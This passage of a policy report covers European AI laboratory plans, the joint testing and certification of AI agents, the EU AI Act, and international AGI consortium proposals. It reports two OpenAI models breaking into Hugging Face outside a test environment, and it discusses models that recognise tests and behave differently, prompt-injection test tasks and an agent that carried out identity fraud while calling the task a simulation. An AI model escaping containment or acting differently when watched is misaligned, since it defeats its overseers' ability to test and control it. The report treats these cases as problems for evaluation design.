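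Both descriptions could be accurate, because a team looking for a successor to today's language models would need to train large models to test its ideas. But the two goals lead to different decisions. A laboratory that has to offer European hospitals and ministries an alternative to American models would copy whatever works best today and update it every few months. A laboratory looking for new methods could ignore the market for years and might produce nothing useful. The communiqué suggests the second goal, which makes EFAI look more like a basic research institute with unusually good equipment.

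That is probably the better choice on a small budget. EFAI could not match the leading companies' spending, so copying them would leave it permanently behind. If its researchers found a cheaper method, they might need far fewer chips. But companies are also looking beyond current models, with much more money, and open publication would let them use EFAI's discoveries immediately.

### What EFAI has to work with

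EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million over the next five years. If this is part of the billion, private companies are providing up to four-fifths of the initial funding. Spread over five years, €1 billion is €200 million a year, about a third of what France, Germany, Italy and Poland together already pay CERN annually.

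€200 million would pay for 400 people at CFG's assumed €500,000 per employee, with nothing left for buildings or equipment. CFG's laboratory would have had 3,000 people. A few hundred excellent researchers can still achieve a great deal, and EFAI does not have to serve customers.

Promises of this kind do not always produce money. OpenAI also began as a non-profit with ambitious research goals, and its backers pledged $1 billion in December 2015. They donated only about $130 million, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making company to pay for its computers. EFAI's partners may be more reliable, but a non-profit laboratory with a growing need for chips comes under pressure to find investors. The seven governments should decide early what they would do if that happened.

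The participating countries also plan to give EFAI access to public computers, amounting to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running without pause. How many calculations EFAI gets from them depends on the type of chip. Suppose each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for the older chips in many public supercomputers:

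100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover at least one final training run of that size, with about 30 percent left over, or several smaller runs. Experiments would be the tighter limit, because researchers need many trial runs to find out what is worth training on a large scale, and EFAI could do far fewer of these than Anthropic.

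The newest chips perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so the same 100 million hours would yield 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times as many. A country that promises hours could keep its promise with a machine that is about to be scrapped. The members would do better to state their contributions in operations, or at least to name the chips.

EFAI would also need many chips in one place at the same time. If each of the seven countries contributed an equal share and spread it evenly over the year, EFAI would have about 1,600 chips running in each country. On 1,600 older chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost five years. Linking the seven machines would help only partly, because the connections between them would be slow. EFAI would get much more from the same allowance if it could use one large machine in short bursts. A gigafactory with 100,000 new chips could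 finish the run in 12 days, using 28 million GPU-hours, a little over a quarter of the year's allowance.

The gigafactories could supply EFAI with computing time. One of them would provide about 876 million GPU-hours a year, and EFAI's whole allowance would use 11 percent of that. The governments could reserve that share in return for their subsidies. But the sites still have to be built, and until then EFAI will depend on supercomputers that climate scientists and physicists also want to use.

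The public computing time could be worth as much as the private donations. At €2.20 per GPU-hour, the cost calculated above for CFG's campuses, 100 million hours a year would be worth €220 million, or €1.1 billion over five years. Hours on older chips would be worth less. If the governments deliver all the hours, they will provide more than half of EFAI's total resources. However, the communiqué says only that they are "planning" to provide them, whereas it calls the €800 million a commitment.

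The cash and computers together would be worth about €420 million a year. Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a week, according to an estimate published by Epoch AI (You).

### Who will control EFAI

EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU introduced in 2022 for projects involving at least three member states. The states apply to the Commission, which approves the consortium and its statutes. Under the general rules, an assembly of the members takes the main decisions, adopts the budget and appoints a director to run the organisation. Member states hold a majority of the votes. The Commission takes part without a vote, but it can veto decisions about work that centrally managed EU programmes help fund.

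An EDIC has some of CERN's strengths. It has its own legal personality, its member states control it, and others can join later. Governments can also set one up without spending years ratifying a treaty. But an EDIC is based on EU law, so the Commission has more influence over it than over a treaty organisation. The founders are all EU members, so they do not include Britain and Switzerland, which belong to CERN and have some of Europe's best AI researchers.

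EFAI has the same legal form as ALT-EDIC, the language project that Juijn and colleagues criticised, but it has fewer members and more than ten times as much money. This should make it easier for the members to agree on a few large projects. They will still have to choose a location for the laboratory, and each has an obvious reason to want it in its own country.

Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, is a member of the laboratory's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). IDEAS is also the only Polish partner in ELAI. An overlap like this could help EFAI and RAISE divide the work sensibly. It could also mean that the same small group of institutes advises on one programme and receives money from the other, so the Commission should require advisers to declare such interests.

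The private partners have clearer conflicts of interest. Schwarz Digits is bidding for a gigafactory, and EFAI might become a prominent customer of whoever wins. AMD would benefit if a famous European laboratory wrote its software for AMD chips, since most AI developers use Nvidia's. Neither interest is improper, and AMD's engineers could help. But EFAI should be free to buy the best chips for its work even when AMD does not make them. EFAI's founders also describe its research as "sovereign", which is odd given that AMD, one of its first donors, is American.

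EFAI's founders have promised open science, which will conflict with caution if one of its models turns out to be dangerous. A research institute can settle such cases as they arise, but it will do so more calmly if rules are already in place.

The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. If EFAI opens in the second quarter of 2027, as Telecompaper reported, the governments have four to seven months from the launch to finish the statutes, obtain approval, find a director and hire the first staff. EuroHPC took more than two years to be able to run itself. EFAI may well have a director and a temporary office by June 2027, but a working laboratory would take longer.

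### Is any of them a CERN?

Hoos and Irgens of CAIRNE have accused the Commission of playing with words when it compares its programmes to CERN. The table compares the three programmes with the six attributes Hoos and Irgens consider essential.

| CAIRNE's attribute | Gigafactories | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No, EU subsidies for companies | No, part of the EU's research funding | No, a consortium under EU law |
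| Independence | Low, with companies investing most of the money | Low, because the Commission runs and funds it | Medium, with states in control but large private donors |
| Council that balances science and politics | No | Advisory board only | Partly, with an assembly of states and a scientific advisory committee |
| Stable long-term funding | Most public money apparently still uncommitted | €107 million for the pilot | Private pledges and planned compute for five years |
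| Visitors who take knowledge home | No, users buy or receive machine time | Partly, through a network of institutes | Possible, but the stated aim is to keep talent in Europe |
| Concentration in one place | Seven large sites | Partners in 17 countries | One laboratory, with computers in several countries |

The charge is fair for the gigafactories. They meet none of the six conditions fully, and von der Leyen's phrase "akin to a CERN for AI" gave a subsidy for data centres the reputation of a great scientific laboratory. RAISE meets the conditions little better, but the comparison with CERN is less misleading because the Commission openly calls RAISE a virtual institute. EFAI comes closest to meeting them. It is also the only one of the three that a coalition of governments started, as CAIRNE wanted for its own laboratory.

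A programme can miss all six attributes and still be useful. CAIRNE took them from a single successful institution, and some matter less for AI. A treaty, for example, would not make chips last longer. CAIRNE's complaint is stronger on scale and continuity. CERN has had a reliable income for seventy years, while the European AI programmes depend on pilots, calls and pledges that run out in a few years. That difference would matter to a researcher deciding whether to leave a permanent post in California.

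The Commission has a reasonable case for a distributed approach, at least in science. Gomez's presentation lists its principles as working across disciplines, spreading excellence, building networks from the bottom up, giving researchers easier access to pooled resources and letting the structure grow as needed. A network can start with existing institutes, as ELAI has done, and add partners without moving anyone. It also gives countries with weaker universities something in return for their contributions to the EU budget. And the Commission can close a failed network more easily than a campus with thousands of employees.

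Despite these advantages, a programme that spreads excellence to satisfy every member state will rarely give one team enough money to do something nobody else can. Networks also tend to define success as cooperation, which is easy to show with joint papers and conferences. These limits hardly matter to the seismologist in Athens, who needs a few colleagues and some computer time, but they could be decisive for anyone trying to develop a new kind of large model.

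EFAI combines the two approaches, with one laboratory and computers borrowed from its members. This could work well if the governments give it long, uninterrupted periods on a few large machines and let the director decide how to use them. If its researchers have to apply separately to computing centres in seven countries, they will spend much of their time adapting software to different machines and waiting to use them. The best researchers will soon get offers from companies where they would not have to wait.

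## Joint validation and certification of AI systems

A centre that tested AI models for several countries could also issue certificates. A certificate is a recognised body's formal statement that a system has passed validation. It has legal or commercial effect, for example by allowing a company to sell the system to hospitals. No international centre of this kind exists for AI. The closest equivalent is a network of government testing institutes from nine countries and the EU, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members have tested models together several times, mainly to learn how to run joint tests, and have found many ways such tests can go wrong.

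Suppose a company has developed an AI agent for hospital booking offices. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. This one reads referral letters, makes appointments and emails patients and doctors. The company wants a certificate that hospitals in several countries will accept.

### Requirements and access

Before anyone tests the agent, the centre has to decide what the agent must not do and how rare failures have to be. "Protects patients' privacy" is too vague to test, so the centre needs a requirement such as "sends personal data to the wrong recipient in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks". To count these failures, testers have to agree on who the wrong recipient is, which can be surprisingly hard. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026), a report on the network's third joint test, describes tasks that some testers considered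 harmful and others did not. One open question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

A requirement can also be clear but measure the wrong thing. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide for testers, warns that automated scoring tends to favour whatever a machine can score easily. For example, the centre could automatically count how often the agent refuses to open a file marked "confidential", but hospitals would rather know whether test results go to the right patient.

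The testers then need access to the agent. If they send their tasks to the company's servers, the company can see them and could train the agent on them, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it works in a real hospital. If the company gives the centre a copy of the model, it risks the theft that Chatham House described. A possible compromise is a sealed computer at the centre. The company would load an encrypted model, the testers would load their tasks, and neither could copy the other's material. Testing this way would be slower and more expensive.

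The centre also has to make sure it tests the product the company will sell. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a popular public ranking differed from the one it had released. A centre can prevent this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the model. The fingerprint would also have to cover the agent's instructions, tools and filters, because changing any of these can change how the agent behaves.

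Agents can do damage during a test. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. A centre would therefore have to cut its test computers off from the internet and simulate the hospital's email and records, although stricter isolation makes it harder to simulate the hospital realistically.

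### How many clean runs are enough

The testers now give the agent simulated tasks and count its failures. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI agent fails in less than 0.1 percent of tasks, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent that failed once in 1,000 tasks would still pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty. The 3,000 comes from dividing 3 by 0.001, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the testers see one failure, they need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

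If hospitals gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day, a failure rate just under 0.1 percent would still mean nearly 100 misdirected messages a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure. In the cybersecurity part of the network's third exercise, an agent could use up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. At an assumed price of €4 per million tokens, a run of that length would cost €10, so 3,000 runs would cost €30,000 and 3 million would cost €30 million.

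Someone also has to check the results. At ten minutes per run, one person would need 500 hours to check 3,000 runs, and 3 million runs would occupy about 300 people for a year. Testers therefore like to use another AI model as the judge, but these judges make mistakes. The two AI judges in the third exercise disagreed with human testers about 23 and 28 percent of the time on average, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute. For most languages, the AI judges were too lenient. They classified one task, in which the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, as harmless. If a judge misses a quarter of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs only show that the failure rate is below 0.13 percent, and testers need 4,000 runs to lower that limit to 0.1 percent.

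The third exercise was much smaller than this. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some requests were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data, or the agent had to notice a password in text it was about to publish. Each model attempted each task only once per language, so even a perfect score would only have shown a failure rate below 1.9 percent.

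One model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 percent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because the testers also counted some harmless failures against them, such as refusing an innocent task or being unable to use a tool. Still, fewer than 3,000 runs are enough to show that such an agent isn't ready for a hospital, and that many become necessary only once a system is good enough to deserve a certificate.

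The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026) followed up with a joint test of whether agents leak data during routine work, when no one is attacking them. They tried to make the tasks more realistic. The booking agent would need to avoid leaks of this kind.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's later work. Testers who repeat the same 100 tasks 30 times have 3,000 runs, but they have tested the agent in only 100 situations. If the agent always confuses patients who share a name and a date of birth, and no task includes such a pair, the testers will not see this mistake.

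Repeating each task is also useful, because the same agent can succeed in one attempt and fail in another. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, in which two models had ten attempts at each task. Seah and colleagues found that, on one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 57 percent of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, compared with 49 percent for the other model. A centre therefore needs many different tasks and several runs of each.

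Faults in a test can hide a model's abilities. UK AISI reports that the two models ran into errors in their simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the errors may have lowered the scores. Such errors are dangerous in a test of whether a model can break into computer systems, because a model that failed only due to a broken simulation would look harmless.

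A model that recognises a test causes a deeper problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software cleaned the exhaust properly only when it detected a test. An AI model might do something similar without being programmed to. Suppose the booking agent recognises 90 percent of the simulated tasks as tests and is always careful in those. Then only 300 of its 3,000 clean runs show how it would behave in a real hospital, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The testers would not know this, because they could not tell which runs the agent had recognised.

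Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In the third exercise, one agent was told to invent a person and apply for an American social security number in that person's name. It did so, but described the task as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. In English alone, the testers noticed at least two cases of test recognition in one model and five in the other. There may have been more, since an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

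A measured failure rate is even less reliable as a guide to attacks, because attackers look for the rare failures that ordinary users only run into by accident. If an agent gives in to one attack in 1,000, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better, because they learn from each attempt and share what works. For resistance to attack, the centre would do better to report effort, such as how many hours skilled testers needed to break the agent's safety rules. A result of 200 hours would be more useful to a hospital than a failure rate of 0.1 percent, though attackers may have better tools a month later.

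### Two detectors and two teams

A second team should repeat the first team's tests, and CERN offers a good example of how. ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at different points on the Large Hadron Collider's ring, look for the same particles. Each detector has a separate team of around 3,000 people. The teams designed their detectors with different magnets and instruments, and each analyses its own data. On 4 July 2012 both announced that they had found a new particle, and their measurements of its mass differed by only about 1 percent. In each experiment, the chance of such a strong signal without a new particle was around one in 3.5 million. A fault in one detector could not have produced the same false signal in the other, so physicists soon accepted that the particle was very probably the Higgs boson.

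Two detectors can both show the same false signal. In December 2015 both teams saw slightly more pairs of photons than they expected at a certain energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about possible causes. The excess disappeared in 2016 when the teams collected more data. Having two teams protects well against faulty equipment and software, but less well against drawing conclusions from too little data.

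The centre would send the same fingerprinted booking agent and the same requirement to two institutes, perhaps in Lyon and Singapore. Each would write its own tasks, build its own simulated hospital and train its own judges. Both would register their plans in advance, and neither would see the other's results until it had finished. If each institute had a 30 percent chance of missing a particular fault and their tests were independent, both would miss it 9 percent of the time. If they used the same public tasks and AI judge, that figure could be close to 30 percent.

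The network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, shows why a second team is useful even for simple tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, their results on primary-school mathematics problems initially differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes compared their code and found that they had extracted answers from the model's text differently and set different maximum answer lengths. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

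Singapore first reported a rate of about 10 percent and later corrected it to about 4 percent. An error of this size could easily decide whether a system passes. The three institutes found the error because their numbers disagreed, and they would probably not have looked for it if they had all made it. A centre should therefore publish both its original and corrected results, as the network did.

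On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores differed because the American institute had spent more time on its instructions to the model. It got 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. All three scores were correct, because a model's performance depends on how well people use it. The centre should test the booking agent with the instructions that hospitals will use. When it tests for dangerous abilities, it should assume that a criminal will put as much effort into the instructions as the American institute did.

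### From the report to the certificate

The centre would have to state in its report what it tested, how many runs it did, what it counted as a failure and which runs it left out. It could not publish everything, because attackers could use the details of a successful attack and companies could train their models on the tasks. Outsiders would have to trust the centre about the details it withheld. Canada's AI safety institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but not about such details, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

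Reports also contain ordinary mistakes. Seah and colleagues write that in the cybersecurity tests, Model E got worse when the testers made its answers more random, while Model F was hardly affected. In UK AISI's summary of the same exercise, Model F got worse. The mistake did no harm in an exercise about methods, but in a report on two competing products it could have made a company lose its certificate.

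To issue a certificate, the centre has to turn an uncertain result into a yes or no. If the two teams' upper limits are 0.09 and 0.12 percent and the requirement is 0.1 percent, it has to choose between failing the agent and paying for more runs. It should decide how to handle such cases before the tests begin, because afterwards the company will argue for whichever reading lets it pass. The certificate's wording also matters, because a hospital manager who sees "certified" may stop checking the agent's emails, even if the centre tested it only in French and on simple appointments.

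Other countries then have to accept the certificate, and they may have good reasons to hesitate, because a model can behave differently in another language. The network's second joint exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules across languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In the third exercise, one of the models answered in the right language in only about half of the Telugu tasks. A hospital in Hyderabad would be wise to ask for its own test, although it could still rely on the centre's checks of the software.

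Recognition can also fail for political reasons. In May 2021, when talks on a broader agreement between Switzerland and the EU broke down, the EU stopped fully recognising Swiss assessments of medical devices. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, although the devices had not changed.

After each update, the centre must decide how much to retest. If the company improves the agent every month and each full test takes two teams two months, the certificate will always be for an old version. A short test might be enough after a change to the appointment calendar, while a newly trained model would need the full 3,000 runs. But the first joint exercise showed that changing a small technical setting can move a score by several points, so the centre could not rely on the company's word that a change was minor. It could run surprise tests on the product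 hospitals were using and withdraw the certificate if the results had worsened.

### The AI Act's assessments

The EU already has a legal framework for certifying AI, though most of it does not apply yet. Its AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk and sets requirements for them, including good data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. Only some cases require an outside assessor, called a notified body. Member states approve these organisations, many of which are private companies.

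| Type of AI | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider if it follows official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and exam marking | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
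| General-purpose models | The provider, with checks by the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The dates for high-risk systems come from a July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The delay is evidence that words like "accuracy" and "robustness" are hard to turn into tests.

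Our booking agent would probably not need an outside assessment, and might not even count as high-risk unless it also decided which emergency patients to treat first. Most other listed uses need no outside assessment either, so the EU will rely on companies' own judgement and on inspections after the sale for much of high-risk AI.

When an outside body assesses a system, the certificate can last up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a product. A significant change to the design requires a new assessment. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply can generally stay there without an assessment unless their design changes significantly. This spares companies from certifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off repairs that might count as a significant change.

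The amendment gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, a small role in certification. The Office becomes responsible for outside assessments of some high-risk systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. This will probably affect few systems apart from biometric ones, because AI in products such as medical devices is mostly excluded. The Commission must assign these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. The Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly.

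The Act also provides for something closer to a shared testing centre. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". They would test products for the authorities that supervise the market, develop new methods and give independent scientific advice. According to the European Commission's *Recital 152*, their purpose is to strengthen the member states' own capacities. They could become the European half of a pair of testing teams, but Article 84 sets no minimum size or budget and does not empower them to issue certificates.

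The EU and its members also fund four testing and experimentation facilities, one each for healthcare, agriculture and food, manufacturing, and smart cities. They opened in 2023 with over €220 million for five years. A company can try out a product there under realistic conditions before selling it. The agricultural facility would suit the fruit-picking robot from the CLAIRE Hub example, and the healthcare facility could take the booking agent. The facilities help developers find faults, but they were not set up to certify products or to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

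### Powers over general-purpose models

General-purpose models do not need a certificate before they go on sale in the EU. Providers of the most capable ones must test them and reduce serious risks, and the AI Office can check whether they have done so. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have the model taken off the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

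These powers solve part of the access problem, because the AI Office can require a company to provide its model, while an ordinary testing centre has to ask. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it still has to know when to ask. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

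The unit that evaluates models is also small, with 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough test kept two teams of six busy for two months, the whole unit could test 18 models a year and do nothing else. The Act lets the Commission bring in independent experts, but many of the best work for AI companies.

### Building and certifying under one roof

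This shortage of experts is the best argument for a single institution that both builds and certifies models. People who train large models know where the faults tend to be and which results look suspicious. A laboratory like the one CFG proposed would have these people and the chips to run millions of tests. Two institutions would compete for the same few hundred specialists, and both might end up with too few.

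The United States tried a similar combination with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the development of nuclear technology from 1946 and later also licensed power stations. Critics argued that it could not judge an industry it was supposed to promote, and in 1974 Congress split it into two agencies. A European AI laboratory would have an even more direct conflict of interest, because it would be judging competitors of its own models. If its model passed and an American one failed, few people in the American AI industry would trust the result, even if the test had been fair.

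The conflict of interest would also limit access to models. OpenAI would be unlikely to give an unreleased model to an institution that was building a rival, however secure its computers were. Separate departments and an independent board might reassure some companies, but the staff would still share an employer and want the same laboratory to succeed. CERN avoids this problem because ATLAS and CMS gain prestige but no market share when one finds a mistake in the other's work.

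Separating the certifying body from the laboratory that builds the models has drawbacks, but they seem less serious than issuing a certificate that nobody trusts. The certifying body could hire people from the laboratory for a few years and bar them from judging models they had worked on. It could also rent chips from a gigafactory. Public funding would also help, because an assessor that depends on fees from the companies it assesses has a reason to be lenient.

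A testing body would still have a good reason to train some models of its own, though these need not be frontier models or commercial products. It could build a fault into a small model, such as leaking data whenever a certain word appears, and see whether its teams found it. In 2010 a few physicists ran a similar test by secretly adding a false signal to the data from two gravitational-wave observatories, LIGO and Virgo. Their colleagues detected the signal and prepared a paper before learning that it was false. Exercises like this would show how often testers miss a fault, which they cannot measure using models whose faults are unknown.

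### What a certificate could cover today

The ten members of the network have agreed in its guide on how to choose existing tests, run them and score them automatically. NIST, the American standards institute, called an earlier version of this agreement a "preliminary consensus" (NIST, 2026). The guide leaves out attacks on a model's safety rules, most of the special problems of testing agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret the results. A safety certificate would depend on all of these. The network plans to work on agents next, which may narrow the gap, but its members have not yet agreed on what score is good enough.

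Certificates are most defensible for narrow uses with a clear right answer. A face recognition system either matches two photographs of the same person or does not, testers can collect many thousands of new photographs, and the system does not detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The booking agent is harder to certify. The centre could certify that a particular version, using particular tools and working in French, sent data to the wrong recipient in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated tasks. It would need to state that the tests included no attacks on the agent, and set an expiry date a few months away.

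No one can test a frontier model thoroughly enough to certify that it is generally safe. If testers get a model to help with a biological weapon even once, they have proved that it can, but if they fail, another method might still work. Joint testing is therefore more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. If teams in Lyon and Singapore both got the same dangerous help from a model, governments would have solid grounds to keep it off the market. If neither team found anything, the centre could publish what they had tried and how long they had spent, but it should not issue a safety certificate.

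## International versions: members, access and security

The European plans leave out the United States and China, where companies make most of the leading models. Since 2023, researchers have also proposed laboratories with worldwide membership, American leadership or a legal monopoly on the most advanced AI. The founders of any such laboratory would have to decide whom to admit and what to share with them. These decisions are hard to separate because each new member is another place from which a dangerous model could leak.

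### Early designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten colleagues, describes two bodies with different jobs. The Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would bring advanced AI to countries that cannot afford to develop it. It would be much like Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. For example, it could pay a company to adapt a model to Wolof or Quechua, then offer the model cheaply to clinics.

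The Collaborative might spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, because a general-purpose model can have both. Ho and colleagues would consider excluding states that are likely to use AI aggressively, or admitting only those that accept safety rules. They also doubt that access alone would help much in a country without good internet connections or trained staff.

Their other body, the AI Safety Project, is the safety centre mentioned earlier. They expect governments that already worry about the risks to start it with companies and civil society groups, and to admit more countries later. It would publish its safety findings, while members could own or cheaply license any commercially valuable discoveries.

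*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes variants of a CERN for AI that largely match the four meanings given earlier, except that one would work on public goods such as clean energy instead of basic research. It also suggests that rival countries could start with small contributions, with each country raising its own as the others did. The more a country contributed, the less it would have left for a secret project of the same size.

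This argument was stronger when people expected training costs to rise sharply. A state that paid €2 billion a year into the laboratory could still afford a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, estimated earlier at €60 million. The experiments leading up to that run would cost far more.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, make cloud companies enforce the ban and stop chip exports to countries that refused to join. Its staff would first try to build provably safe models that matched existing ones, and would make the models more capable only if this succeeded.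 *Taking control* (2023) supports the same consortium and proposes that it also prevent illegal development elsewhere.

### Allies, middle powers and an Intelsat for AI

Later designs are more selective about members. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would begin with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield considers CERN a poor model because particle physics has few military uses, and prefers the model of the F-35 fighter, which the American government developed with allies and Lockheed Martin. Countries that paid more towards the F-35 got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield admits that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and overspending.

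*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Holger Hoos of CAIRNE, proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI expertise but too few resources to keep up alone. They would share a few core sites, train models together and probably license them to their own companies.

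The blueprint is optimistic about these countries' resources. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but these include Europeans and Canadians who now work in California and would have to be willing to leave. Chips are a bigger problem. In October 2025, the clusters that Epoch AI had recorded in G7 countries other than the United States held the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the American total. The EU's gigafactories could raise this figure considerably, but Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that most new chips would have to come from American companies.

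The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than a physics laboratory because it sold a service and AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan and a draft treaty. "Intelsat for AGI" would be founded by nine countries. Five are members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because chip makers depend on their industries. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three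 to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

| Design | Members | Mission | Control of compute | Who gets the results | Private laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies, perhaps only those that accept safety rules | Bring advanced AI to countries that lack it | Largely left to companies | Members, at fair prices | Suppliers |
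| AI Safety Project | A few governments at first, more later | Make AI reliable and hard to misuse | Its own chips, for research | Everyone for safety findings, members for the rest | Lend models by agreement |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | Be the sole developer of advanced AI and put safety first | Ban on all other runs above 10²⁴ operations | All members for the benefits, few people for the methods | Keep specialised AI, lose frontier work |
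| Belfield's partnership | The United States and its allies | Develop frontier AI securely | Shared clusters, backed by export controls | Partners, possibly in tiers | Partners, later absorbed |
| Bridge-power partnership | Middle powers | Build competitive models under members' control | Pooled clusters | Members, probably through licences | Build products on the shared models |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, others can buy in | Build AGI under a temporary monopoly | Approval needed for outside runs above 10²⁷ operations | Shareholders, with cheap access for cooperative outsiders | Contractors, or shareholders without votes |

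The two compute limits in the table differ by a factor of 1,000, and neither looks right today. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 times MAGIC's limit, and the public was already using it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so Forethought's limit would have let the company train them without permission.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the compute that a capable model needs, and would lower their limit in response. If the compute needed fell tenfold every two years, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only 10²⁴ in 2030. A hundred of the newest chips could do that many in about four months. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips by its power consumption, but a hundred chips fit in an ordinary server room.

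### What a laboratory can share

An AI laboratory can publish its results as freely as CERN does if its models have modest capabilities. Apertus, a Swiss language model well behind the most advanced ones, is free for anyone to download. According to the Dhaka Courier, laboratories and cloud providers in several countries have pooled their chips so that people can also use it free of charge.

A laboratory with a dangerous model would have to guard it. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct international cooperation, preparations for epidemics and independent safety research.

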